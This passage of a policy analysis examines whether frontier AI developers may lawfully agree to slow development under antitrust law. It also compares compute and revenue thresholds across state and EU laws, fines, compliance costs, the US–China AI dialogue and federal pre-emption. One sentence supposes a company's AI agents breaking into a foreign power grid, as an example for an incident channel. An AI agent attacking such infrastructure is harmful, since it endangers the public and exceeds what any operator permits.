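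Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws cover dangerous and defective products and contain no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same years, said companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, also thought existing law allowed enough cooperation on safety, and offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a specific concern.

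These officials are probably right about most safety cooperation. A developer doesn't need an exemption to warn its rivals about an attack. But Amodei raised the question of whether competitors may agree to slow down, and the officials' comments on sharing information about threats don't answer it. Mondaq's analysis makes the same distinction, and reads Kanter as willing to protect that sharing but not conduct that looks like a cartel. That position amounts to rejecting private agreements to slow down, and developers would be unwise to find it reassuring.

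Kanter's claim that companies can make safe products without coordinating is the weakest part of the officials' case. Any developer can test its own model for longer, but the race models show why it may not want to if its rivals don't wait.

Other critics doubt the motive behind the request for an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The American Conservative predicts a cartel that would help Anthropic and other established companies at the expense of newcomers.

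A speed limit that bound only the leading companies would help newcomers by giving them time to catch up. The leaders would therefore want the limit to cover their followers too, and here the critics have a point. The leaders might choose a limit that is easy for them and hard for everyone else. They would also have an excuse to meet regularly and discuss their plans, and enforcers would struggle to tell whether they had delayed a launch for safety or to keep prices up.

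### Ways to get legal protection

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research. It requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who wins a lawsuit over the disclosed conduct can recover only actual losses, not three times as much. Developers could use these protections for joint research on alignment or monitoring.

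Holland & Knight calls the act's protection partial. The act generally doesn't cover promises that restrict a partner's other research, unless they are needed to protect the project's secrets. A limit on how fast each company develops its own models restricts its other research, so developers couldn't bring such a limit under the act by attaching it to a safety project.

A company can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both can take months, but at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A letter would suit a well-defined plan for common tests, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

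In 2014 the two agencies said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to block it, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Woodward cited the statement as a possible model for AI. In 2015 Congress went further and gave companies a temporary antitrust exemption for sharing this kind of information, which explicitly excluded price fixing. Similar rules could cover dangerous agent behaviour or new ways around a model's safeguards, but the 2014 approach probably wouldn't settle questions about pace or release timing, according to Mondaq's analysis.

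The agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026). The guidelines had included a safe harbour for groups with a combined market share of up to 20 percent. The leading AI developers would have exceeded that limit, and the safe harbour also excluded agreements that are illegal per se, as the International Center for Law & Economics points out.

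The agencies were considering a replacement by May 2026, when the institute asked them to clarify the rule of reason and ancillary restraints. In September, Woodward said the Justice Department was also considering guidance on AI safety. Neither document appears to have come out by early December. In either one, the agencies could explain how they read the law, but they couldn't create an exemption that Congress hasn't passed.

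Congress came closer to creating an antitrust exemption for AI companies than the public debate in September suggested. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption, proposed by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

The Banks–Schiff exemption had not become law by late November. Congress was still working on the defence bill and hoped to pass it by the end of the year, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The debate over AI in the bill had by then turned to chip exports, and it is unclear whether the final text will include the exemption. In his November essay, Amodei asks for three bills on chips in connection with the defence bill, as thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier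 Essay*.

An American exemption would also not apply in Europe. Developers that sell their models there would still need to satisfy the European Commission, which has already punished companies for agreeing to limit technical progress.

### The same limit as a private agreement and as a law

Antitrust law can treat the same slowdown very differently depending on who decides it. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer that finds a dangerous capability in a model should pause the relevant work and notify the other developers, which should pause too. All of them would resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. The paper describes four ways to organise this, with quite different antitrust consequences.

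In the first version, each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to slow down. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model restrain each other in this way. Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply because there is no agreement, and American courts don't treat such parallel behaviour as an agreement without further evidence.

Announcing a conditional pause is riskier. Lawfare quotes one leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. The FTC can challenge an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the agency accused the advertising company Valassis of using a call with investors to offer its main rival a truce on prices. A public statement about safety is easier to defend, but a lawyer would still worry if the statement named a rival and proposed terms.

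In the second version, the developers promise one another to pause, the agreement that Holland & Knight warns a court could condemn outright. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests. The auditor could keep their secrets, but the companies would still have agreed with one another to pause.

In the fourth version, a law requires developers to pause. A company that obeys the law has made no agreement with its competitors, so it needs no exemption, even if the same limit would have been illegal as a private contract. Legislators can also consider effects on people outside the market, which judges applying the rule of reason mostly can't. The law also covers developers that would never have signed a voluntary agreement.

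The limit has to come from a law or a valid order made under one. In the 1930s, major American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that such tacit approval gave them no immunity. The White House Accord's signatories therefore shouldn't assume that an official's presence at their meetings makes an agreement lawful.

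Government limits also have opponents. In August the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said that any AI regulator would become "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and an advantage for China, according to Fortune. Delay is a fair objection to a regulator that has to approve every model, but it applies less to a limit on computing power, which a developer can obey without waiting for approval. The objection about China applies to both policies and to a private agreement among American companies.

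Limits on AI development are hard to enforce, whether a government or the companies themselves set them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. A government can at least order inspections and fine a company that hides a training run, but companies that caught a rival breaking an illegal agreement couldn't ask a court to enforce it.

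Developers don't need a waiver to lobby together for such a law. In a 1961 case about railroads that had lobbied against truckers, the Supreme Court held that competitors may campaign jointly for legislation even if they hope it will hurt their rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore draft a legal limit on the pace of development and propose it to Congress, as long as they didn't agree to start following it before it passed.

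## Which developers the rules reach, and what breach and compliance cost

Developers not covered by a legal limit on the pace of development can keep racing. When only one of the three developers in Gan's model slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals still devote 35 percent of their computing power to capability research, down from 50 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is only 27 percent of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three.

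Most of that reduction comes from the restrained developer's own models. By Gan's formulas, the risk would fall to about 61 percent even if the developer's rivals ignored it.

A law that bound two of the three developers would do much better. Applying Gan's formulas and interpolating between his results gives a risk of about 17 percent. With nobody left to race, the third developer would cut its research share to roughly 4 percent. But it would have about an 86 percent chance of winning the prize, so the two companies under the law would have good reason to oppose the law.

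### Where the laws draw the line

| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue | Developers it probably catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | No minimum | Anyone with such a model on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | All five American frontier developers; smaller companies have lighter duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million | Much the same large companies |
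| Illinois' act, mostly from 2028 | A threshold set under the act | Over $500 million for most duties | Much the same large companies |

The California figures come from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). California counts affiliates' revenue too, so Google can't fall below the revenue threshold by moving its AI work to a small subsidiary.

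Engineers estimate a model's training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) and the number of text fragments it trains on. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion fragments. Its estimated training compute was therefore 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

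The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Anthropic's 2024 revenue was $386 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would have avoided the heavier duties all year, although it was already one of the leading developers. A company that sells nothing could avoid them indefinitely. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised about $2 billion in 2025 without a product. If such a company trained a frontier model and used it only for its own research, it wouldn't have to send California the summaries of internal risks required of larger developers.

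### How a capable model stays below the line

Better algorithms can let developers reach a given capability while staying below a compute threshold. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years. V3, a model the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by a rule-of-thumb estimate, a third of the EU's threshold. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests.

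Developers can use distillation, training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all of its training. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing used to distill it cost more than $5 million.

A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or running many copies together. These thresholds count the computing power used to build a model, so the count would be the same for one agent as for the 1,200 that shared OpenAI's message board.

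Legislators can let officials adjust which models and developers a law covers. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year. Ziosi and colleagues treat which companies to cover as a choice California still has to make as it implements the law. Developers gain less from designing a model to fall just below the threshold if a regulator can add dangerous smaller models to the list, but the regulator first has to learn that such a model exists.

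### Abroad, in the open and inside the company

Laws usually apply to foreign developers based on where they sell. A Chinese company that offers a large model to Europeans has to comply with the EU's AI Act, but one that sells only in China doesn't.

Whether foreign developers would overtake American ones under an American speed limit depends on how far behind they are and how they make progress. If they are four months behind and make progress independently, a limit that delays American companies by a year would put the foreign developers ahead. But if they keep up partly by copying or distilling American models, the limit would slow them too. A short delay is therefore easier to defend against this objection than the long one under Gan's common rule.

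The EU's rules for systemic risk also cover open-weight models, which anyone can download, but a user who removes a model's safeguards may have few duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as its provider only by using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and removing safeguards can take far less. Free models also put pressure on the companies that the rules cover, because those companies need something better to sell.

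A developer can also avoid rules about release by keeping its best model for its own research. Illinois slightly narrows this gap. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, according to National Law Review. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, and a developer can avoid the requirement by doing the work in another state.

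### The US–China dialogue

No national law can bind both American and Chinese developers unless they sell in the same market. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

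The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington could use it to tell Beijing that the US government hadn't ordered an attack. For that to work, the two sides need to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military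 SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

None of this limits how fast anyone develops AI, and Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The United States has instead tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. On 16 November, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to Lau and colleagues. China threatened countermeasures. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead lets the leading developer be more careful, so chip controls could give American developers room to slow down. The controls could also make China less willing to accept a joint limit, which would require a way to check compliance.

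### A fine and a month's lead

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Illinois can impose the same maximum fine for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more.

Anthropic reported about $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts, so its figures are less certain. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion in October. She explained that the earlier $70 billion figure was an attempt to count sales through cloud partners the way Anthropic does. An unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* put third-quarter revenue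 at $10 billion, and OpenAI declined to comment.

The table compares these revenues with the fines. The OpenAI figure for 2025 and both forecasts for 2026 come from the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| One month's revenue | $5.7 billion (third-quarter average) | $4.2 billion (October rate, unconfirmed) |
| Time to earn $1 million | About 8 minutes | About 11 minutes |
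| 3% of 2025 revenue | $138 million | $390 million |
| 3% of forecast 2026 revenue | $1.6 billion | $1.1 billion |

The EU's fine is far larger than California's, but it lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue because it depends on the previous year's turnover. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two companies' combined annualised revenue grew 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026.

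A month's revenue is only a reference point for the cost of a one-month delay, because a developer still earns money from its existing models while it waits. It loses its position in the race instead. In Gan's main scenario, a one-month head start is worth about 2.5 percent of a developer's expected payoff. If we take Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation as that payoff, the head start is worth about $32 billion. This estimate is very rough, and it would fall by about half if a head start mattered half as much.

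A fine, like the delay for failing a test, deters a violation only if its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds the gain. With a gain of $32 billion and an even chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $64 billion, more than Anthropic's forecast revenue for 2026. A fine of that size might bankrupt the company, so a regulator that wants to stop a developer from rushing needs the power to keep the model off the market.

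Small fines can still deter companies from breaching duties that cost little to meet. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident doesn't usually delay a model, so a company has little to gain by refusing. A listed company that makes false statements about safety also risks investor lawsuits, which could cost more than a state fine.

### Compliance costs and small companies

Critics say regulation protects established companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors that newcomers can't. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues estimated in 2022 that it drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones.

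Frontier AI laws apply to far fewer companies. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year: $1 million for a moderately thorough audit, at the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, and the rest for about a dozen specialists. That would be a quarter of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 million, 1 percent for a company at the $500 million threshold, and about 0.01 percent for Anthropic.

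The company with $20 million is unlikely to have a frontier model, however. Training one with 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 percent of top speed. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, so computing power is a much higher barrier to entry than compliance. By the same calculation, training a model at the EU's threshold costs only $14 million, so the critics' argument is stronger there. It will also get stronger as chips get cheaper, because a fixed threshold will then cover smaller companies. Better algorithms will also let developers train more dangerous models below the same threshold.

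Anthropic, an established developer, has argued that transparency duties should apply only to the largest developers, to spare start-ups whose models carry little risk of catastrophe. This weakens the claim that it supports regulation simply to keep newcomers out, though its proposal to limit the pace of AI development raises a separate worry about competition.

Revenue exemptions also carry a safety risk, because in the race models a newcomer close behind the leader adds to the danger even if it has no customers. California's compromise is sensible because it spares smaller frontier developers the most demanding paperwork but still makes them report serious incidents.

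### The fight over state law

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A federal law that sets a ceiling stops states from demanding more than it does, while one that sets a floor overrides only weaker state laws.

Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on them. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law, and the White House has itself asked Congress for a national standard.

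A June 2026 draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

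Developers gain most from a federal ceiling, especially a low one. They would deal with one set of rules and might escape Illinois' annual audits, depending on how courts read "new". But states couldn't correct the federal law if it proved too weak. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports Utah state representative Doug Fiefia's objection that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

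A floor would leave more power with California, New York and Illinois. The strictest state could in effect set the rule for the whole country, because developers are unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each state. The public would gain if that state's law were good, but people in other states would have no vote on it, even if it were bad.

Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA warns that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. He has a point about age verification rules, one of his examples, but the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group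 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate is therefore little help in judging the cost of complying with frontier rules, which only three states have enacted, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The two sides are closer on frontier AI than on AI in general. The National Governors Association wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks while states keep authority over issues affecting consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Anthropic also prefers a federal law, but it endorsed SB 53 because it did not want to wait for one (Anthropic, 2025).

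Federal pre-emption of state laws would change the duties of the five leading American developers more than it would change which of them the law covers, since all five already do business in California. A federal law could add stronger enforcement, such as the commerce secretary's proposed power to suspend a model. If Congress instead set a standard that states could not exceed, without such a power, developers would have simpler rules to follow and would still be almost as free to race.
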